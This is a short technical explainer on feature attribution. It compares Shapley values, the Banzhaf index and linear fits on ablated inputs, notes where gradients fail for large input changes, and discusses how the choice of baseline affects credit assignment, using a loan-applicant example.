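Shapley values can differ from the scores that best predict a model's output on ablated inputs. Take the product of three features, all equal to 1, with a baseline of zero. The Shapley values are 1/3 each. The linear model that best predicts the outputs of all eight coalitions gives each feature 1/4, which is its Banzhaf index, an alternative to the Shapley value from the study of voting power. The squared errors of this model add up to 0.5. Those of an additive model built from the Shapley values add up to 1.67, because it has to match the output exactly when all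 the features are present or all are absent. The linear model predicts better, but its scores don't satisfy completeness. Ablated inputs can also be as unrealistic as the mixtures behind Shapley values, as when a prompt loses half its sentences.

The gradient is already the right tool for finding which small change would most affect the output, and tuning it to resemble SHAP would make it worse at this. It is unreliable for large changes, though. At x = 1, the slope of 3x − 2x² is negative, so lowering x slightly raises the output, but lowering x to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0.

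When dividing credit among features, the choice of baseline may matter more than the choice between Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a rejected loan applicant, who can finish high school but can't become younger. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, both methods give age no credit and assign the whole difference in the model's output to features the applicant could change.
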